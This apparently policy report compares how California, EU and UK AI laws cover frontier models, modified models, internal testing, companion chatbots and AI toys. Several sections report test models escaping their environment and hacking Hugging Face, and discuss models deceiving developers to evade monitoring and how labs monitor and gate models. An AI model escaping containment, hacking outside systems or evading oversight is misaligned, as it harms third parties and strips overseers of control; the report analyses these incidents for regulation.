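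Every frontier developer in California must publish a short report on each frontier model it releases and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise the results of its risk assessments. The duty to follow the framework is the one at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

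New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that both, like California's law, focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than 15 days. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

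The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the new model's computing cost more than $5 million. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's. California's law has no rule on distillation, so it covers a distilled model only if that model's own training passes 10²⁶ operations.

Distillation is one reason training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its Act, the first stage of training used 90% to 99% of the compute, and more compute reliably meant a stronger model. Companies now also improve models through distillation, synthetic training data and reasoning training. The AI Act's explanatory text says to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. California's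 law doesn't mention this compute, so a company could argue that it doesn't count.

### Later versions of the same model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model still counts as the same model when the company that developed it changes it after the main training run, even after release. The company does not have to start its compliance work again with each update, but it must keep its documentation current. A Code of Practice sets out the details for models with systemic risk. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, or they can show compliance in another way.

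A company that signs the Code must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the company must repeat the assessment if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, or if the way people use the model or AI systems integrate it has changed substantially or is about to. Companies also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, which can depend on elapsed time, training compute, the number of people with access, or the tools available to the model.

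This would probably cover the hypothetical chat model that gains a browser and eight-hour tasks, which Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks do not clearly require the company to review before launch. Under the Code, the company would have to consider whether the browser undermines its Model Report, where it explains to the Commission's AI Office why the risks are acceptable. The Code lists access to additional tools as an example of a change that can undermine the report. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it has to update the report before releasing the change in the EU.

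The company still decides whether a change is large enough to matter, much as it does under its own framework. But the AI Office receives the full Model Report and the company's unredacted safety framework, so it can challenge the decision. For its most capable models, a company must generally also update the report every six months, which limits how long a questionable decision can go unexamined.

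The Code sets lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. Suppose a company has fully assessed a large model and wants to release a smaller, cheaper one. The company compares the two models separately for each systemic risk. The smaller model qualifies if it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, creates no materially different way for the harm to happen, and has no known difference that could be expected to increase the risk. The company then does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report, bring in outside evaluators or provide the six-monthly update.

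Anthropic used similar reasoning when it compared Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5. The exemption saves companies from repeating expensive tests on weaker models, but applying it to a model in a new kind of product would be risky. If a company assessed its large model as a chatbot and sells the small one as a browser agent, the small model's different tools could make it riskier despite its lower benchmark scores. The Code's last condition should cover this case if the company takes tools into account.

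California requires a new report when a company releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but it requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough. A company could therefore write a narrow definition that ignores new tools, but if it wrote a broad one, it would have to follow it.

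The report must list the kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. If a company gave a text model the ability to speak, the old list of outputs would be out of date, but the law does not classify speech as a substantial modification. Adding image input would not change the list of outputs, even though the experiments on image models found that pictures can weaken a model's refusals.

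### What counts as a release

The EU's duties mostly begin when a company places a model on the market, whether through an API, as a download or inside its own product. Recital 97 of the AI Act excludes a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so an AI company can't rely on this exclusion for its most powerful models.

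The model's release date also matters for products launched later. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. If a company builds a new agent on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, the model may still be in this transition period.

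California law defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition covers apps, APIs and downloadable weights, but excludes access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model, such as letting a few outsiders test it.

A public release labelled "experimental", such as Google's launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, would be harder to exclude. The law does not specify whether exclusion depends on the company's purpose or the user's, but a company that offers a model to everyone for everyday tasks would have a weak case for it.

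Once a company has deployed a model and published its report, releasing the same model in another product does not clearly require a new report. If a frontier model were released first in the API and later in ChatGPT, as GPT-4.1 was, California would require a report at the API release. The ChatGPT release would require another only if the company had substantially modified the model, even though it would reach a very different audience.

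SB 53 is stricter about a company's own use of its models. A large developer's framework has to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer also has to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model extensively internally. It sends the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer may therefore have legal duties for an agent that only its staff can use, well before the public hears of it.

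### When another company modifies the model

In the EU, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this is decided case by case, but that the Commission will generally presume a significant change if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original model did.

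The table shows how the test applies to four changes another company might make to a hypothetical original model that needed 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A third of that is 1 × 10²⁵.

| Change | Training compute added | Share of the original | Presumed to be a new provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the model to a browser | None | 0% | No |
| Fine-tuning on customer support chats | 3 × 10²¹ | 0.01% | No |
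| Long specialised training in biology | 6 × 10²⁴ | 20% | No |
| Very extensive retraining | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes |

The test is a poor measure of danger. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and giving a model a browser can make it much more capable with no training. If two companies modified a model one after the other and each added 6 × 10²⁴ operations, they would together add 40% of the original compute, but neither would reach a third alone.

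The high threshold does keep small businesses from taking on a model developer's duties just by training a chatbot on their product manuals. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says that companies that fine-tune a model become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and describes the one-third test as if it were the only route. That is firmer than the case-by-case standard in the guidelines. A company that removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning could cite the FAQ to argue that it is not a provider, while a regulator could answer that the change in risk was significant regardless of how much compute the company used.

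A company that doesn't know how much compute the original model needed, and can't estimate it, can use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using that figure would make the 20% modification in the table count as a significant change, so a company could have more duties only because the original developer kept its figures secret.

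California's law has no separate test for modifications. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to train a frontier model. Lightly fine-tuning a downloadable frontier model does not make a start-up a frontier developer, and the original developer's report does not describe the start-up's version.

The definition is less clear for large modifications. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 9 × 10²⁵ more. The resulting model, at 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, appears to be a frontier model, but each company has used less than 10²⁶. The second company might count as a frontier developer, because the law includes the original run in a model's total, but it could argue that the definition refers to compute the developer itself has used. In the EU, it would clearly have met the one-third test.

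SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have avoided this problem by applying to anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later.

The table summarises the main boundaries in the EU and California.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
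| Models | General-purpose models; systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Foundation models above 10²⁶ operations |
| Later versions | Same model, but signatories of the Code reassess it after substantial changes in use or integration | New report for a "substantially modified version", as the company's framework defines it |
| Release | Placing the model on the EU market | Giving a third party access, unless mainly for development or evaluation |
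| Internal use | Excluded for some ordinary models; disputed for testing before release | Large developers assess the risks and send summaries to the state |
| Modification by another company | Modifier presumed to be a new provider above one-third of the original compute | No separate test |

### Claude models below California's threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The LessWrong user backslashN reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). California also counts reinforcement learning toward SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the models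 below it are not frontier models under that law.

Anthropic did not name them. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, guessed that they included several Opus models, and that Mythos and Fable had probably used more compute. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer, but SB 53 requires reports only for the models above the compute threshold. System cards for the others would be voluntary, at least in California. Anthropic's own scaling policy covers all its public models regardless of compute, so it goes further than the law here.

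The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is ten times lower and may well cover these models. Anthropic said many of them used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations, but did not say whether any used less than 10²⁵.

The disclosure also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check which models a compute threshold covers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that people outside Anthropic had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude, and that leading developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. Someone relying on public estimates could easily have concluded that SB 53 covered a Claude model when it did not.

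### Why the Hugging Face hack fell outside SB 53

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), California's law did not require the companies to report any of these incidents.

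McCandlish reportedly said that the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident because they relied on the 10²⁶ threshold alone. He appears to have taken this from California's review of its AI laws. He also said that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures, so his statement is not independent evidence of how much compute OpenAI's models had used.

The text of SB 53 suggests another explanation, which would apply even if both models were above the threshold. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported such harm from the Hugging Face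 hack.

The fourth kind comes closest. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception. An ordinary test of hacking skill has a different purpose, so the exclusion would not necessarily apply. But the state would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and not just broken out.

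*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold", which could refer to the amount of compute, the kind of harm or both. If the models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, covering the incident would have required a lower compute threshold and probably also a broader definition of an incident.

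OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, published a proposed amendment in August that addresses the definition. It asks California to make developers monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, including conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The hack would fit that description even though nobody was hurt. But the proposal still applies only to frontier models, so it would not cover a capable model below the compute threshold.

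Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill defined safety incidents more broadly, to include a model acting on its own without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That definition might have covered the hack, though SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for its original models.

### The EU's research exemption

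The hacks raise a different problem in Europe, where the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before a company puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

The exemption has a sensible purpose. Companies have to run dangerous tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, and strict rules for unfinished models could discourage this testing. The argument for the exemption is strongest when a company has never released the model and runs the tests inside an isolated network.

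But the Act's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A test that attacks another company's servers has real-world effects, even if its designers meant it to stay in a simulation. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, which seems to describe a planned trial more than an accident. On that reading, a company that carefully planned a trial with real users could face more duties than one whose agent accidentally escaped a simulation.

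Other parts of the rules suggest that the Act also applies before a model is released. Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but it excludes models used only for research before release from the definition of a general-purpose model. The Code of Practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, requires companies to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. These commitments would have much less legal force if the Act did not apply before release.

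The exemption is also harder to claim for a model already on the European market. The Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that removes the filters from a released model and tests it privately is no longer testing a model "prior to" its release, even if nobody outside the company has used that version. Whether the exemption applies could therefore depend on the facts about each tested model.

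The Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-October how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Hugging Face hack happened shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, but the duties were already in force for new models, so an investigation could still examine how the companies had assessed and contained their models.

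### A threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the American threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. McCandlish said Anthropic had called the higher figure a starting point when it supported SB 53. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold might bring more of its models than of theirs under the rules. McCandlish also argued that regulation should consider a model's abilities and how fast AI is speeding up research, not just the size of a training run.

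David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in October to a federal bill with the lower threshold. He said Anthropic had written the bill. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

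The number of models above 10²⁵ operations will probably grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. This supports Sacks' point that a fixed threshold covers more developers over time, although one large company can release many of the models. The forecast may also be somewhat high if outsiders have overestimated the compute used to train other companies' models, as they did with Claude.

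Better training methods have the opposite effect. If they became three times as efficient every year, a company could match a model that had needed 10²⁶ operations with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. Soon after that, an equally capable model would fall below even the lower threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many unremarkable models and still miss some capable ones.

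A revenue test answers part of Sacks' objection. Under California's existing structure, a start-up with a model above the threshold but less than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a short report and disclose critical incidents, but would not need a safety framework. Lowering the threshold only for companies above the revenue line would exempt the start-up from those duties too. However, a small company can also train or modify a dangerous model, and SB 53's opening findings acknowledge that further legislation may be needed for smaller developers.

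By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can predict how much compute they will use because they plan their training runs, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the amount is hard for outsiders to verify unless developers have to publish or report it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it implements the law.

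OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies pace their own development partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects the result of training, so it would show gains from more efficient methods that would not show up in the amount of compute used. But Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Pachocki did not propose loss as a legal threshold, and it would work poorly as one for agents, because neither loss nor training compute changes when a company connects a finished model to a browser.

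In November 2026, California published recommendations for rules that depend less on when a model is released. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, expand incident reporting, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such standards could cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face hack. Until the state changes the law, each company's framework still determines which modifications require a new report.

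## Laws that attach duties to the service or its use

Putting a finished model into a toy changes its audience and likely harms, but not the compute used to train it. Some laws therefore base duties on what a product does and whom it reaches, whichever model it uses. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes two laws that California adopted about two weeks apart in 2025. SB 243 is a law of this kind and applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot, whereas SB 53 applies to developers of very large models.

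### California's companion chatbot law

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. The definition depends on what the system can do, not how the company advertises it. An analysis for the California Legislature distinguished general assistants such as ChatGPT from products marketed as companions, such as Replika, but the definition could cover both. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also concludes that a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it meets the definition, unless an exclusion applies.

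SB 243 has three exclusions:

- bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical help
- video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to stir a user's emotions

The word "only" limits the first exclusion, since many people use ChatGPT both for work and to talk about their lives. According to the California State Assembly's summary, the July 2025 version of the bill excluded only customer service bots. Legislators later exempted smart speakers and video games and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, which lost the bill some of its supporters, according to another analysis for the California Legislature.

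The duties apply to the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users in California. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring at-risk users to crisis services.

If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

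### Which chatbots the UK's Online Safety Act covers

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to services that publish pornographic images, video or audio, let users share content with each other, or let them search more than one website or database. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, explains in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that a chatbot is covered if it does any of these things or is part of a service that does. Adding web search to a chatbot can therefore create new legal duties for its provider.

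Adding a share button can also bring a chatbot under the Act. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* explains that an app becomes a user-to-user service if people can share the chatbot's output with other users. According to Ofcom (2026), images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet are generally outside the Act unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other.

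In February 2026, the UK government promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* then let ministers extend those rules to any "AI service", meaning an internet service that can generate AI content, no matter how small a part of the service that is. Ministers can exempt particular kinds of service.

The government opened a consultation on using this power on 8 December 2026. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are asking only how to close the gap. The consultation also covers agents and generators of images, video and audio. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

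The new power covers illegal content and the use of AI to commit certain serious offences. It does not extend the Act's separate duties to protect children from harmful but legal content. In the Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, criticised the government's proposal for this omission and for not defining a chatbot. Leaving the term undefined may be an advantage, because a narrow definition could exclude the next type of product. Omitting the duties to children is more serious, because much of the harm a chatbot could do to a child is legal.

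### High-risk and prohibited uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates uses as well as models. It bans a few practices, such as exploiting a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. It also lists high-risk uses, including ranking job applicants and inferring people's emotions from their faces or voices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, design it for human oversight and check that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The Act phases in these duties, and some do not yet apply.

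Under Article 25 of the Act, another company can become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is a change not planned for in the original assessment that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

A recruitment firm that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system without training the model. The EU's one-third test for modified models, by contrast, counts only added training compute.

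The chatbot's original provider would then have to give the recruitment firm the information and technical access it needs to comply. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. If the provider's terms include a sentence ruling this out, the recruitment firm could still have to meet all the duties without much of the information it needs.

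### One model in three products

Suppose a company offers a general chatbot that searches the web. A second company uses the same model for a companion character in an app that has no search or sharing. A toymaker then puts the character inside a teddy bear for young children. The table shows which duties would apply and to whom, assuming each product is available in all three places.

| | General chatbot | Companion app | Teddy bear |
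|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Probably applies; chatbot company | Applies; app company | Probably applies; toymaker |
| UK Online Safety Act now | Applies to search; chatbot company | Does not apply, unless the app can produce pornography | Usually does not apply |
| UK Act if extended | Illegal-content duties; chatbot company | Illegal-content duties; app company | Illegal-content duties, unless exempt; probably toymaker |
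| EU AI Act's rules on use | Disclosure and bans; chatbot company | Disclosure and bans; app company | Disclosure and bans, possibly high-risk duties; toymaker |

The companion app clearly falls within SB 243, and the app company is responsible for complying. The company that made the model has no duties under SB 243 for this app, even if the model's training caused the problem. In the UK, by contrast, the search duties end because the app does not search, although a character designed for emotional attachment may well be riskier than a search assistant. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that "two chatbots that pose a similar risk can have different protections in place".

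Under the EU AI Act, the app company becomes the provider of a new AI system and must make sure users know they are talking to AI. The Act does not list companionship as a high-risk use, but the app could become a high-risk emotion recognition system if the company added a voice feature that inferred users' moods from their tone. A text-only version would not, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data, such as a voice or face.

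The toymaker might claim SB 243's exclusion for voice assistants, but a bear sold as a child's friend would be unlikely to qualify. The robot Miko 3 told a researcher it would feel very sad if the researcher left, which is the kind of reply the exclusion rules out. Miko 3's maker might still argue that the robot's memory is too poor to sustain a relationship and that it is therefore not a companion chatbot.

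Even if SB 243 applies, it would not prohibit much of what the Kumma bear did. Its rule on sexual content covers images, and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct, so a graphic spoken explanation might not break it. SB 243 also has no rule against telling a child where to find knives. A toymaker could set up the required suicide protocol and reminders every three hours and still sell a bear with Kumma's main faults.

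The UK's proposed rules could cover an internet-connected toy bear, but telling a child where the kitchen knives are is not normally illegal content. In the EU, the bear would be high-risk if the AI is the toy itself or one of its safety components, and if toy law requires an outside body to assess it. The EU ban on exploiting a child's age applies whether or not the bear is high-risk. But if the bear only pressured a child to keep playing, a regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely.

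### Grok on X and in its own app

The sexualised images that Grok made in January 2026 showed how much the UK law's coverage depended on the product in which a model was used. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later into whether X had done enough to assess the risk of illegal images, prevent their spread and remove them quickly. Ofcom could investigate because X lets users share content.

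Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, such as an image that undressed a real woman. It could only consider whether xAI had broken the separate rule that requires age checks to stop children from seeing pornography.

Other UK laws applied to both surfaces. The Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully and had adequate safeguards against harmful images. Neither question depends on whether anyone shared the images. On 6 February, it became a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. That law also covers private use of the app, but it places the responsibility on the user.

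| UK law | Grok on X | Standalone Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act: illegal content | Ofcom investigation still open in October | Ofcom cannot investigate the creation of images |
| Online Safety Act: children and pornography | Ofcom set this part aside without findings | Ofcom was considering an investigation in February |
| Data protection law | Investigation opened in February | Investigation opened in February |
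| Ban on creating or requesting intimate images | Applies to the user | Applies to the user |

The X investigation had produced no findings by 14 October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had noticed that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed it, and Ofcom decided to concentrate on illegal content. If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

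The European Commission opened its own investigation into X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines.

Parliament has also made it an offence to make or supply something for use as a generator of fake intimate images, according to Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026). In January, however, the government said the planned ban would cover only apps whose primary purpose is "nudification". The online safety charity SWGfL objected in *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal* that a company could avoid such a ban by making nudification one feature among many.

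The offence for child abuse images raises a similar problem. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet describes it as covering models optimised to make such images, so it would probably not cover a general image model with weak filters. The broader "AI service" power would fill much of this gap because it depends on what a service can generate rather than its main purpose.

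The same Act requires platforms and search services to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's report. This should limit the spread of an image made in the standalone app, but only after someone has posted it elsewhere.

### Proposals on AI toys

In March 2026, US senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate toymakers. Their letter asks the FTC to use its existing powers against unfair and deceptive business practices and to enforce the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the collection of data from children under 13 (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026). It also asks the agency to consider seeking court orders to halt misleading marketing while cases proceed.

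The senators found more than 2,000 results for "AI toys" on Amazon. Sellers described the toys as tutors or as "a safe, gentle friend", with little evidence for either claim. The FTC could act on such claims without deciding whether a toy is a companion chatbot or which model it uses. But a toymaker could respond by making fewer claims without changing what the toy says. The privacy law has a similar limit, because a company could get a parent's consent to record a child and still sell a toy that gives dangerous answers.

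*UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that British campaigners found at least 28 AI toys on sale with no evidence of safety testing. One of them, a plush bunny that could imitate a parent's voice, gave sexual responses to an adult posing as a young child. The government began investigating the bunny, and Amazon started removing it from sale after a journalist asked about it.

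### When a product's use changes

Rules that attach to a service continue to apply when a company changes the model inside it. If a toymaker replaced OpenAI's model with a small one trained on far less compute, SB 243 would still apply, but SB 53 might not cover the new model. The disadvantage is that regulators have to deal with each product separately, although the model's developer might be able to fix the same fault in hundreds of products at once.

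The definitions can also include too much or too little. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warns that SB 243 might cover ordinary website chatbots and virtual assistants. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes the definition in New York's companion law as slightly narrower because it refers to a chatbot's ability to remember users or start conversations unprompted. A company could more easily design a product to avoid that definition, for example by removing the product's memory.

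A product can also come under a service-based rule without a new release. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act by classifying it as a search engine. The classification depended on how ChatGPT worked and how many people used it. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had passed the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had four months to start meeting the extra duties, which include assessing risks to children and to users' mental wellbeing.

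People's reasons for using a general assistant can also change. Eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots, and both children and adults turn to them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). A child may start to treat a homework assistant as a confidant without any change to its code. SB 243 partly allows for this because its test is whether a chatbot can meet social needs, but an operator has the extra duties towards minors only if it knows that a user is a minor. The EU's rules on changes of purpose are harder to apply to gradual shifts. If a manager who uses a chatbot to summarise job applications starts asking it which candidates are best, the employer may have made it a high-risk system without the chatbot company knowing.

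## Ways to keep protections attached when products change

Many coverage gaps open because nobody has to decide whether an old protection should apply to a new product. Companies and regulators can force that decision in several ways. Some of these methods have already delayed releases or changed published findings, while others exist only in other industries or in laws that have not taken effect.

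An example makes the methods easier to compare. A company has sold a text chatbot for a year and wants to add a browser agent that can read web pages, fill in forms and buy things while signed in to the user's accounts. The model's weights stay the same.

### Covering every product by default

A company can write its rules so that each protection covers every product and every way of accessing the model. A team that wants to leave out a protection then has to record who approved the exception, which users it covers, what replaces the protection and when the exception ends. AWS already does roughly this with Claude Fable. It blocks customers who allow no data storage unless they have a time-limited exemption.

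Anthropic had a much looser exception for its filters against biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the problem, which the company disclosed in August. Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the replies. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging, so no reviewer received the suspicious exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out someone seeking a biological weapon.

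Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from other safety testing, and 62 came from neither.

The usual objection to default-on filters is that they block legitimate work. Here, about 95% of the flagged conversations came from Anthropic's teams or from safety testing, so a few narrow exceptions could have protected most of that work without exempting 50,000 people. The real filters might still have interrupted many harmless exchanges that the later search did not flag.

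A default written into a policy can also fail if someone leaves the wrong setting on. An easy way to check for this is to compare the number of exchanges a model handles each day with the number its filters examine. In Anthropic's case, the difference would have averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day.

OpenAI had a similar gap. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as its Sol model. That removes some discretion, but someone still has to judge a new model's capability correctly. Both cases are good evidence against leaving coverage to a setting or a guess about capability, but they don't show how well a default rule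 works once a company adopts one.

### Reviews before release

A release gate is a point that a model or product cannot pass until someone approves it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. During research, OpenAI focuses on containing the model. It tests the model's alignment before staff can use it, and before public release it also has to prepare for misuse by a very large number of people.

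Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leaders' decisions on safeguards, and it can halt a release.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses this power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had asked for more data before its final review in many other cases. The campaign calls this evidence limited. The testimony predates the November rule and does not show that the delayed models were safer when released.

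Gates of this kind can miss a product change like the browser agent. OpenAI's stages follow a model from research to release, and the chatbot's model has already passed through all of them, so adding the browser requires no approval unless the company also has a gate for products. OpenAI's older rule on "significant new features" could cover this case, but only if OpenAI decides that its earlier reports no longer apply.

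Gates and the monitoring that goes with them take time and computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring uses classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token, and it is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin reports that this adds about 20% to the computing needed, so a 50-day training run would take about 60 days on the same hardware. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks in August, but this followed a break-in by an unmonitored model, so part of the delay resulted from too little oversight.

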